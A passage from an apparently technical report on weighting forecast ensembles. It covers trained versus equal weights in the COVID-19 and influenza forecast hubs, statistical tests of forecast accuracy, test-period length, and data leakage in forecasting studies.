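Discounting improved the scores by 4% to 11%. But the comparison covers only four forecast dates in the summer of 2020, and the best method varied between regions with no clear pattern.

### Trained ensembles in the US pandemic

The largest test of using recent performance as a guide comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared equally weighted ensembles with "trained" ones, which select or weight their components by past performance. The forecasts covered weekly cases and deaths in US states and territories, one to four weeks ahead.

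Every week they scored each forecaster over a rolling window and divided its score by that of a simple baseline, which projects the latest count forward. If *r*ₘ is this ratio for forecaster *m*, its weight is

$$w_m = \frac{\exp(-\theta\,r_m)}{\sum_j \exp(-\theta\,r_j)}.$$

They chose the θ that would have given the ensemble its best score over the window. A θ of zero gives equal weights, and larger values give more weight to the better forecasters. With θ = 5, two forecasters with ratios of 0.8 and 1.0 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Once the forecasters have been scored, the analyst only has to estimate θ, however many forecasters there are.

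From July 2020 to April 2021, researchers tried training windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks, as well as the full history. There was slight evidence that 8 to 12 weeks worked best. They also tried separate weights for each forecast horizon. With a four-week window, this left only one week of forecasts for learning the four-week-ahead weights, because the outcomes for later forecasts were not yet known.

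The settings for the trained ensembles, a 12-week window and the ten best forecasters, were chosen on 3 May 2021 and kept until the evaluation ended in March 2022. During development, the trained ensembles had beaten equal weights for both cases and deaths. In the later evaluation they were still better for deaths, but their average weighted interval scores for cases were about 2,000 to 2,400 worse than those of the equally weighted median. A few forecasts near the peaks of very large waves may account for much of the difference.

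A few forecasters were consistently good at predicting deaths, which tend to follow reported cases, but case forecasters had no comparable early signal. In July 2021 only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. The ensemble had raised the model's weight just as its performance dropped. The same happened with another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

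A shorter window would probably not have solved this. Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week, and these were only weakly related from one week to the next. Using a window of any length means assuming that recent accuracy will last at least as long as the forecast horizon, and for case forecasts it often didn't.

Capping the weight of any one forecaster helped more. Caps of 0.2 to 0.3 greatly improved the case forecasts but made little difference to the death forecasts. Ray and colleagues found this only after seeing the outcomes, so they advise caution. The Hub made the trained ensemble its official forecast for deaths in November 2021 and adopted a cap of 0.3 in January 2022.

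In Europe, the same trained method did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so for many countries few of the ten best forecasters had made a forecast. A mixed ensemble whose experts each know one region would have the same problem.

### Later tests on influenza and COVID-19

The US influenza forecasters repeated the comparison over three seasons, with windows of two, four and six weeks and the limit of 0.3. The table, from *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, gives the trained median's score relative to the untrained median's. Values below 1 mean the trained median did better.

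| Window | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

For national admissions, a six-week window was best or tied for best in the first two seasons but worst in the third, which had several peaks and rapid changes. Nobody could have known beforehand that a shorter window would suit that season. The researchers suggest keeping the untrained median for now.

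The state results favour short windows more than that advice implies, since the two-week window beat equal weights in all three seasons. This may be because two weeks of state data contain dozens of outcomes per horizon, while two weeks of national data contain at most two. However, the gains in the last two seasons were only 3% and 4%, and three seasons are too few to be conclusive.

The submitted models had changed from one season to the next, so the researchers couldn't carry weights over and had to wait at least six weeks each season before the trained ensembles could start. In 2022–23, when influenza came early, not all of the trained ensembles were ready before the peak.

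In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) tried rules that favour recently successful models but keep some weight on the others in case conditions change. They combined ten models over three US waves, using either the latest 10 days or a window that grew from 30 to 80 days. The best of these rules had lower average weighted interval scores than equal weights, but point forecasts improved less clearly, and simple averages remained competitive in several settings. Karami and colleagues used final, revised case counts throughout. They also appear to have weighted each model by how well it matched the same days used to fit it, which would favour flexible models.

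### Survey experts and models in the euro area

In *Combining Bayesian VAR and survey density forecasts*, Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues study the ensemble closest to the kind this report considers. They forecast euro area growth and inflation one and two years ahead, from 2001 to 2019. Their 13 statistical models included 12 Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series together from their past values. The expert forecast was the average probability distribution from the European Central Bank's survey. The models used the data as it stood at each survey's deadline.

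They had so few outcomes that they used an expanding window. They weighted all components equally for the first eight quarters. After that, they chose the non-negative weights that would have made the past outcomes most probable. For the models alone, these weights did better than equal ones.

The survey never received a very large weight. It had little effect on the growth forecasts, but it received weight more persistently for inflation in the second half of the period. The table compares the weighted models alone with four ways of using the survey. Values are ratios of the continuous ranked probability score, so those below 1 mean that the survey helped.

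| Forecast | Growth, one year | Growth, two years | Inflation, one year | Inflation, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 0.994 | 1.091 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Survey added as a component | 0.997 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.020 |
| Models shifted to the survey's mean, then weighted | 0.935 | 1.080 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| Models given the survey's mean and variance, then weighted | 0.966 | 1.102 | 0.943 | 0.964 |

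Adding the survey as a component made almost no difference. For inflation, the survey alone was better than the ensemble that contained it. The experts' central forecasts were good, but their distributions were too narrow. The survey received little weight because the weighting method heavily penalizes narrow distributions when they miss. Shifting each model's distribution to the survey's mean kept the experts' central forecasts without their overconfidence. This improved three of the four forecasts by 7% to 8%, but made the fourth, two-year growth, 8% worse. An analyst who wants experts as a separate component could instead widen their distributions before weighting them.

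Part of the survey's poor record came from its questionnaire. In early 2009 the lowest answer available for growth was "below −1.1%", and the actual figure was close to −5%. The survey later added ten lower ranges. With an expanding window, the earlier forecasts still count against the experts, although the form that limited their answers has changed.

The pandemic reversed some of these results. By early April 2020 the experts had widened their forecasts for the end of the year, while the models' data still showed little effect from the virus. Once the extreme figures entered the data, the models' distributions for mid-2021 stretched from −40% to +40% growth. Using the survey's narrow distributions now helped, including as a component of the combination. Bańbura and colleagues had not adapted the models to such extreme data, and the episode covers only seven quarters. Still, it shows that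 weights estimated in calm years can be too low for experts when the data stop being informative.

Results for US inflation also depend on the horizon. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) combined the US professional forecasters' survey with a similar model, using a rolling window. For the current quarter, equal weights had an error score of 1.19, against 1.10 and 1.11 for two sets of estimated weights. One year ahead, equal weights were best, with 1.70 against 1.76 and 1.74. This is consistent with estimated weights performing worse when errors arrive late and overlap.

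### Reweighting a live ensemble

Analysts should write down how they will change the weights before the forecasts start. The plan should state when they will reweight, the window or discount factor, the score, the largest weight allowed and how they will treat missing forecasts. Without a plan, analysts are likely to reweight after a conspicuous miss and favour whichever component got that event right. Reweighting more often than new outcomes arrive has no benefit. For a quarterly survey with a one-year horizon, once a year is usually enough.

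The schedule can include exceptions for known changes in a component, such as a rebuilt model, a new questionnaire or a panel that has lost half its members. After such a change, the component's old record is less useful for predicting its accuracy, so it is sensible to move its weight back towards an equal share until it has a new record.

An equally weighted ensemble should run alongside the weighted one from the first forecast, with the same components and deadlines. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that the US Hub produced both kinds. If the weighted ensemble starts to perform worse, the analyst can switch to the equally weighted one, which will already have a record of real-time forecasts. Ray and colleagues argue that a change of method should rest on solid evidence from such forecasts, because public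 health users need stability.

The analyst also needs an archive of every component forecast as issued, with its date, the model version or panel members, and the data available at the time. The archive should include the ensemble forecasts and the weights used to produce them, so that an analyst can later calculate how the ensemble would have performed with any other window or discount factor. It should also keep dated versions of the outcomes. Ray and colleagues warn that forecasters' relative performance can shift dramatically between the first reported figures and the revised ones.

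## How long the test period must be

An analyst who runs a weighted ensemble and an equally weighted one side by side gets two scores for every outcome. One ensemble's average score will nearly always be lower, even if the two are equally good. How strongly the difference suggests that one ensemble is better depends on the number of cases and on how much independent information each case adds.

### Comparing two forecasts case by case

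The standard approach is to score both forecasts on every case, subtract one score from the other, and analyse the differences. Some outcomes are hard for everyone to forecast, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. Suppose each forecast's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across cases, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.82. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15. An analyst who scored the two forecasts on separate sets of cases would need about 5.6 times as many cases in each set to get the same precision.

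Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test in 1995. If *d̄* is the average of *n* differences and *h* is the horizon, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega/n}}, \qquad \hat\omega = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences *k* periods apart. If the forecasts are equally accurate and *n* is large, the statistic falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. *Comment* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2015) describes it as essentially a t-statistic that allows for dependence. The statistic uses only the scores, so it works equally well for a regression and a panel of experts.

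In short records, the estimated covariances can make ω̂ negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. For example, if the estimated variance is 1 and the estimated covariances at lags one to three are 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, then ω̂ is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that negative estimates occur frequently with multi-step forecasts and samples of realistic size. One remedy they examine is a variance estimator that can't be negative.

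A weighted ensemble is also hard to test against a simple average of the same components, because the best weights may be equal. If they are, the two forecasts converge as data accumulate, and the numerator and denominator of the test statistic both shrink towards zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) presents a test for models that may overlap, which adds a small random disturbance to both.

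### The number of cases

An analyst who wants to plan a test has to decide how small a difference it should be able to detect. If the true average difference is δ and the differences have a standard deviation of σ, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it with

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent cases. For a Brier difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, that is (2.8 × 7.5)² = 441.

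Successive differences are often correlated. If they follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, each difference keeps on average a fraction φ of the previous one's distance from the mean. The test period must then contain (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times as many differences as it would if they were independent, which is three times as many when φ is 0.5.

| True difference in Brier score | Independent cases | Cases with φ = 0.5 |
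|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 212 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,323 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 5,292 |

For a single monthly series, 1,323 cases would take 110 years.

The standard deviation of 0.15 corresponds to two forecasts 15 percentage points apart on events with an even chance of happening. Suppose one forecaster says 50%, which is correct, and the other says 65%. The second forecaster's score is better by 0.1275 when the event happens and worse by 0.1725 when it doesn't, so the first has an average lead of 0.0225. Detecting that lead would take about 350 cases. If the second forecaster had said 55%, the lead would be 0.0025 and detecting it would take more than 3,000 cases. Halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number of cases needed, so a test rarely shows which of two versions of the same ensemble is better. Choosing the wrong one then makes little difference to accuracy.

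### Overlapping horizons and clustered outcomes

Overlap between long-horizon forecasts reduces the information in the test period, as it does in the calibration period. The 80-quarter calendar has 14 test forecasts, which are equivalent to about five independent forecasts after dividing by the same factor of 2.75.

Five cases are far too few even for an easy comparison. If the errors of the model and the expert have variances of 4 and 2 and are normal and uncorrelated, the difference between their squared errors averages 2 but has a standard deviation of 6.3. The analyst therefore needs 78 independent cases to detect this difference reliably. With four-quarter forecasts made every quarter, that means 216 forecasts, or 54 years. With the 14 test forecasts, the analyst would have roughly one chance in nine of detecting that the model's mean squared error is twice the expert's.

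Clustering has the same effect when many outcomes depend on the same event. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the share of states that a forecaster calls correctly. With *N* states, *T* elections, and a correlation of ρ between any two states' results in the same election, the variance of that share is

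$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}.$$

More states reduce the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. With a correlation of 0.3, the 50 states and the District of Columbia together count as about three independent results.

The formula also applies to the Supreme Court test by Montgomery and colleagues, with votes in place of states and cases in place of elections. The test's 214 votes come from about 24 cases. The next table shows how many independent votes they amount to, and the smallest Brier difference the test could detect with 80% power if the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.15.

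| Correlation between votes in the same case | Equivalent independent votes | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.086 |

EBMA's lead over the experts was 0.05. With a correlation of 0.5, a true lead of that size would produce a significant result only about three times in five. The ensemble and the experts often gave quite different probabilities, so the real standard deviation was probably larger than 0.15, which would make a significant result even less likely.

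An analyst can avoid estimating the correlation by averaging the differences within each court case and running the test on the 24 averages. For forecasts of many countries, the analyst can average the differences within each month instead, but the test must then allow for dependence between months. In the insurgency study, the same countries tend to have insurgencies all year, so the 348 observations might be worth little more than 29 independent ones, one for each country.

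### Telling election forecasters apart

Presidential elections are an extreme case because they provide only one national result every four years. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how long it would take to distinguish a skilled forecaster from a pundit who picks winners by flipping a coin. They assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit's guesses are independent of the forecasts, and that elections are independent of one another. These assumptions all make the task easier. The table shows how long it takes for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more elections correctly than the pundit.

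| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight, the best-known forecasting site, had called three of the last four elections correctly, which corresponds to the 75% row.

Distinguishing two informed forecasters takes longer. Grimmer and colleagues supposed that the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each election, and compared a forecaster who always says 89% with others who give lower probabilities. The correct forecaster needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who says 50%, 100 years against one who says 70%, and 2,588 years against one who says 85%.

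These figures are still optimistic because they are based on a 95% chance of being ahead. The usual standard for a test is an 80% chance of being ahead by a statistically significant margin, which would take roughly three times as many elections.

They also simulated all the state results, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. In each of 40,000 simulated histories, the same election recurred 1,000 times with the same polls and economic conditions, and only chance changed the outcome. They compared the true model with four others. Because the simulation assumed that FiveThirtyEight's model was correct, the results can show how long it takes to detect a difference between models, but not which real forecaster is best.

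| Competing forecast | Years needed, state Brier scores | Years needed, error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 | 156 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | More than 4,000 |
| PredictIt | 88 | 176 |

Scoring forecasters on state results allows a much shorter test period, but it does not measure their accuracy on the national result. One forecaster can be more accurate than another on the average state but less accurate nationally, because a few large, close states decide the election.

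The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the Economist's forecasts, objected to the coin-flip comparison in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). Forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, so scoring only the winner discards most of the information in a landslide. Models based on the economy and incumbency correctly showed one side heavily favoured in 1984 and 1996, when a coin flip would have been an absurd forecast. Grimmer and colleagues replied that even a forecaster who had been right 85% of the time since 1980 could not have been shown to beat the pundit until 2028.

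A calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose one candidate's share of the vote varies around a tie with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of two. This forecaster would call 83% of winners correctly and need 13 elections to have a 95% chance of beating someone who flips a coin. Scored on squared error in the vote share against someone who always predicts a tie, the same forecaster would need six. Scoring the vote share therefore roughly halves the test period, but with an election every four years it still lasts 24 years.

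The margin helps much less in choosing between good forecasters. If two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.2 points and a correlation of 0.8, it takes about 112 elections for the better one to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Gelman agrees with Grimmer and colleagues on this point and thinks it essentially impossible to choose between reasonable forecasts by their accuracy alone. A few elections can still discredit an extreme forecast, such as the 99% chance of victory that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016.

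A mixed ensemble for rare events has the same problem. Its test period can reveal a badly overconfident component, but it can't show which of two sensible ways of weighting the rest is better. The benchmark matters too. In comments that Gelman published, Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight suggested replacing the coin-flipper with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. This is a harder and more useful standard, because anyone who follows politics can already predict the result in states like Wyoming.

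### Choosing the split date

When the record has a fixed length, each forecast added to the calibration period leaves one fewer for the test period. Analysts often choose the dividing date without explaining it. In *Racing Horses*, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011) criticise political forecasting contests for this. One of their examples is a conflict warning system, funded by the US Defense Department, that was trained on 1998 to 2004 and tested on 2005 to 2006. Its developers didn't explain the choice of dates or give error bounds for the forecasts.

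If the start date of the test period is unexplained, it is hard to rule out that someone tried several dates. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how much this can raise the rate of false positives. They compared a small regression with a larger one that adds useless predictors, re-estimating both as each new observation arrived. They allowed the test to begin anywhere from 10% to 90% of the way through the data and kept the most favourable date. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 15% of the time with one added predictor and nearly 22% of the time with five.

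False positives are most likely when the split date is late. Searching only the split dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the data gave false positives more than 10% of the time. If a predictor does help, the test is most likely to detect it when an early split leaves a long test period. A strong result that appears only in a short, late test period therefore deserves more suspicion than one from a long test period.

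Hansen and Timmermann illustrate this with monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. They tested whether the default spread, the difference in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds, helped to forecast returns. Tests that began between the early 1950s and early 1970s usually gave p-values below 0.05 or 0.10, while tests that began earlier or later gave no significant results. The smallest p-value was 0.034, but it rises above 0.10 after adjustment for the search over dates. For the dividend yield, the smallest p-value was below 0.001 and remains significant after the adjustment.

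With one added predictor, the smallest p-value over all these dates has to be below 0.013 to count as significant at the 5% level. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, offer a related remedy. They calculate the test statistic for many lengths of the estimation window, take the largest or the average, and compare it with critical values that allow for the search. Their method also protects against the opposite mistake of happening to choose a window that hides real predictive ability.

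These adjustments were derived for regressions, and their exact thresholds don't apply to an ensemble that includes experts. The simplest protection is to fix the split date before scoring anything. The analyst can decide how many forecasts are needed to estimate the weights, leave the necessary gap, and use everything after it for testing. If the analyst shrinks the weights towards equality, a short calibration period is often enough. Reporting the results for every other feasible date lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the date chosen.

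An early split is preferable only up to a point if the ensemble's weights stay fixed. The coefficients in the regressions that Hansen and Timmermann studied keep improving throughout the test, but fixed weights don't, so splitting too early means testing a worse ensemble for longer. Updating the weights on a schedule announced in advance avoids much of this problem, provided the same schedule will apply in live use.

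### Accuracy with known or estimated parameters

A test also depends on what "equally accurate" means. Many tests compare two models as they would perform if their parameters were known exactly. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, write this hypothesis as

$$E\left[(Y_{t+1}-f_t(\beta_1^*))^2 - (Y_{t+1}-g_t(\beta_2^*))^2\right] = 0,$$

where β₁\* and β₂\* are the values that the parameter estimates would approach with unlimited data. They propose testing instead whether

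$$E\left[(Y_{t+1}-f_t(\hat\beta_{1t}))^2 - (Y_{t+1}-g_t(\hat\beta_{2t}))^2 \mid \mathcal F_t\right] = 0,$$

with the estimates that the forecaster actually had at time *t*, and given all the information 𝓕ₜ available then.

Using the actual estimates tests the whole forecasting method, including how much data went into it. With enough data, a test of the first hypothesis would favour unequal weights for the closely matched forecasts with error variances of 2.2 and 2.0, even though weights estimated from 20 cases do worse on average than equal weights.

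The other change is that the comparison takes account of what the forecaster knew. Suppose an expert panel's squared error is 3 lower than a model's in recessions and 1 higher at other times, and recessions make up a quarter of the record. The average difference is zero, so an ordinary paired test shows no difference. An analyst who regresses the differences on a recession indicator known at the forecast origin can detect the pattern and could use it to change the weights. But this requires a record with several recessions, and most expert records contain one or two.

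Giacomini and White limit the length of the estimation window so that estimation error never disappears, which suits rolling windows better than expanding ones. In a simulation study, McCracken (2019) finds that their tests can work well in large enough samples, but that the version for average accuracy isn't valid in every setting. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the conditional hypothesis can't be exactly true when a forecaster uses a rolling window, and that the approach can give too many false positives. These criticisms affect the p-values, but not the case for testing forecasts as the forecaster would have issued them.

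### Does a test period waste data?

Some econometricians think that analysts shouldn't hold back data when testing whether a predictor has any value. Inoue and Kilian (2002) argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that an ordinary t-test or F-test on the full record is as reliable as a test on held-out data. Both tests give false positives at the stated rate if the researcher uses the right critical values, and both give too many if the researcher tries several models and reports the best. Holding out data doesn't prevent this, because the researcher can look at the out-of-sample results and then try another model.

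The choice then depends on which test is more likely to detect a real effect. In simulations where each candidate model had one predictor, Inoue and Kilian found that full-sample tests detected real effects more often than out-of-sample tests for every sample split they tried. When they allowed for a search over two models, full-sample one-sided t-tests still did better, but full-sample F-tests sometimes did worse than out-of-sample tests that re-estimated the model each period.

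In the example with error variances of 4 and 2, a regression on all the recorded errors would need about 63 independent cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the best weights are unequal. A paired comparison of squared errors would need about 267 test cases to show that the ensemble with the best weights beats the simple average, and the analyst would first have to estimate the weights from other cases. Yet estimated weights are worth using, on average, after only about eight cases. An ensemble can therefore be better than its benchmark for decades before the test period is long enough to show it.

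Hansen and Timmermann (2013) further supported the objection in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*. They proved that a common out-of-sample test is equivalent to the difference between two Wald statistics, which measure how far estimated coefficients are from zero relative to their uncertainty. Diebold points out that all of the test's power therefore comes from the data after the split. He concludes that comparing models this way loses a lot of power and brings no extra benefit, at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann considered.

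Diebold writes in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that he and Mariano meant their test for comparing forecasts, not models, and that simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist for comparing models. According to Diebold (2017), theoretical work has shown that researchers who still select models out-of-sample can recover much of the efficiency they lose by using bagging, which averages results over many resampled versions of the data.

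Hansen and Timmermann's 2015 comment defends out-of-sample tests by arguing that useless predictors are less likely to pass them. They simulated 50 observations and useless predictors, and measured how often the best regression with four predictors beat the true model by a fixed margin. A single regression did so 5% of the time in-sample, but a researcher would have to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a pool of 20 to have the same chance out-of-sample. This protection depends on using standard critical values, and it weakens if the researcher also searches over split dates.

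The objection applies less to a mixed ensemble than to a regression. A full-sample test needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable the observed data are under each possible set of parameters, and an expert has no such formula. Hansen and Timmermann note that the steps behind a judgemental forecast are hard to formalise. Unless those steps are formalised, nobody can calculate how closely an expert "fits" the full record or what penalty to apply for complexity. The experts' recorded forecasts are the only evidence of their accuracy, and Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare recorded forecasts.

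The analyst does know how the weights were estimated. With a short record, the analyst can use every recorded pair of forecasts to test whether the best weights are unequal, then use a separate test period to measure the finished ensemble's error. The first test concerns the best possible weights, not the ones the analyst estimated. If it doesn't favour unequal weights, the analyst can use a simple average, which needs no calibration period and leaves almost every forecast made after the model's training available for testing.

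## What goes wrong when data are used at more than one stage

Even a long test period gives a misleading score if its outcomes have influenced the forecasts. The ensemble then usually looks more accurate than it will be in live use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields, which together had found such errors in 329 papers. They consider this a lower bound because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code.

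Reusing data also distorts the weights in an ensemble of models and experts. Most kinds of reuse give the models too much weight, because an analyst can tune, rescale and refit a model many times but cannot do any of this to a recorded expert forecast.

### Tuning and weighting on the same outcomes

Many models have settings that the analyst chooses by trying several and keeping the one with the smallest error. The chosen setting did best partly by chance, so its error on those outcomes is too low as an estimate of its error on new ones. If the analyst then uses that error to set the model's weight, the weight will be too high. This is a milder form of the bias from fitted values.

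Suppose the model in the earlier example has a true squared error of 4 under each of ten settings, and the expert's is 2. The analyst compares the settings on 20 cases. If the settings' squared errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best setting will appear to have an error of about 3.1. The model's inverse-error weight is then 0.39 instead of 0.33, which raises the ensemble's true squared error only from 1.33 to 1.35. If the settings' errors were unrelated, the best setting would appear to have an error of about 2.3, and the ensemble's true error would be 1.44, which is still lower than the 1.50 from equal weights.

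ViEWS uses the same calibration period for tuning, corrections and weights. Hegre (2023), in *Building and improving VIEWS, a political violence early-warning system*, describes a later version that uses data from 2014 to 2017 for all three, and notes that ensembles "can be over-fit to calibration partition". In the 2020 version, this reuse probably did little harm because most of the country models were random forests, which average many decision trees, and they ran on default settings apart from the number of trees. The model that the team tuned most heavily was in the grid-cell ensemble, where every component had an equal weight.

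A likely sign of this bias is that a model's error rises more than the expert's between calibration and testing. Tuning a model requires only the model and the outcomes, so analysts can often avoid the bias by tuning on the years before the expert record begins. This leaves all the years with expert forecasts available for weighting and testing.

### A disputed forecast of civil war

In 2016, David Muchlinski and three co-authors reported that random forests predicted the onset of civil war much better than logistic regression. *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It* (Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, 2018) concluded that the study had used the same cross-validation to tune the model and to report its performance.

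They first showed the danger with artificial data. They created 2,000 observations, 5% with a positive outcome, and added 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome. No model can rank such cases better than chance, which means a precision-recall area of 0.05. Scores on 500 held-out observations were close to this value, as were cross-validated scores when they ran the whole procedure separately inside each fold.

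Two other procedures gave scores that were much too high. In one, the researchers discarded negative cases to balance the data before dividing them into folds, so the test folds were artificially balanced too. In the other, they tuned a model by cross-validation and then reported the best version's score on its own training data. That version showed no skill on the held-out observations.

They then trained the random forest on the civil war data for 1945 to 1989. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the data for 1990 to 2000.

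In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) reply that they did run an out-of-sample test, on years after 2000, but posted the wrong code and data and later lost part of the originals. They rebuilt the test and report very similar results. They also object that 1989 is a poor year to split the data, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars.

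This objection is partly reasonable, since some of the fall from 0.43 to 0.07 may come from changed conditions rather than from reusing data. But 0.43 measures fit to the training data, so it is not evidence of forecasting skill, whatever date separates the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that the original study had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. After they corrected this error, random forests did no better than logistic regression.

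Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 civil war studies that had shared their code and data. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. Correcting one of these studies cut the complex model's lead in area under the ROC curve from 0.14 to 0.01. Nobody could have found these errors from the papers alone, so anyone judging an evaluation needs its code.

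### Choosing the winner on the test period

An analyst who scores many ensembles on the test period and reports the best one will overstate its accuracy, even if every forecast is otherwise out-of-sample. Suppose 20 ensembles are equally good, and the difference between any two ensembles' Brier scores on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier planning example. With *n* test cases, the best of *M* such ensembles appears to improve on its true score by about

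$$c_M\,\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{2n}},$$

where *c*ₘ is the expected maximum of *M* independent standard normal values, which is 1.87 for 20. With 50 cases, the winner therefore looks 0.028 better than it is. If the true Brier score is 0.20, the analyst would report 0.172.

| Equally good ensembles compared | Apparent gain, 25 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
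| 5 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.02 takes 441 independent cases, but with only 50 cases, selecting the best of the 20 ensembles produces a larger apparent difference by chance alone. In an ordinary paired test, the selected ensemble would appear significantly better than an equally good benchmark about 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single ensemble chosen beforehand. The apparent gain is smaller if the ensembles are more alike, and would be about 0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

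Choosing the ensemble with the best score doesn't harm the forecasts, and it helps if some ensembles really are better. But the outcomes used to choose it have become calibration data, so it still needs to be tested on other outcomes. Forecasting competitions have the same weakness because they pick a few winners from scores on the same questions. *WOMAC* (2025) proposes another scoring method, which predicted experts' later performance more reliably than the standard one.

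Trying several scoring rules gives an ensemble more chances to win. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* by announcing the evaluation metrics in April 2023, more than a year before the forecast window opened. The teams also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, for which the outcomes were already known. According to the summary of its entry, one team chose how many past months to use for each country by minimising its error "in the test set". Its scores for 2018 to 2023 are therefore not out-of-sample, although its forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 are.

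### How ViEWS used its test period

Hegre and colleagues used the test years 2016 to 2018 to check each model in the 2020 version of ViEWS, comparing the ensemble's area under the precision-recall curve with and without that model. Their rule was to drop a model if including it lowered the score by more than half a standard error. They estimated the standard error from how much the score varied across 100,000 random samples of forecasts paired with their outcomes.

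All 16 country-level models passed, so this rule didn't change the country ensemble or its reported score. A harmless model was also unlikely to fail by chance. The rule used the standard error of one ensemble's score, but the two ensembles in each comparison shared 15 models. If their scores had a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the difference would be only a fifth as large, and a harmless model would fail less than 1% of the time. The sampling treated country-months as independent, which makes the estimated standard error too small. If the true standard error were twice the estimate, a harmless model would fail about 11% of the time.

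Redesigning the ensemble could have had a larger effect. Hegre and colleagues examined the pilot's errors for 2016 to 2018 and found that it overestimated the risk that conflicts would continue, as in Sudan, and underestimated the risk in peaceful countries such as Eritrea. They revised the set of models to correct these errors, then tested the new ensemble on the same three years. The decision to use EBMA for countries and equal weights for grid cells also appears to rest on results for those years.

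No exact correction is possible, because nobody can count the designs the team would have chosen if events had turned out differently. As a rough estimate, suppose the test years provide only as much information as 100 independent cases, and the team in effect chose the best of 20 equally good designs whose probabilities typically differed by five percentage points. Selection would then have lowered the Brier score by about 0.007. The reported improvement for state-based conflict was 0.022, so most of it would still be real.

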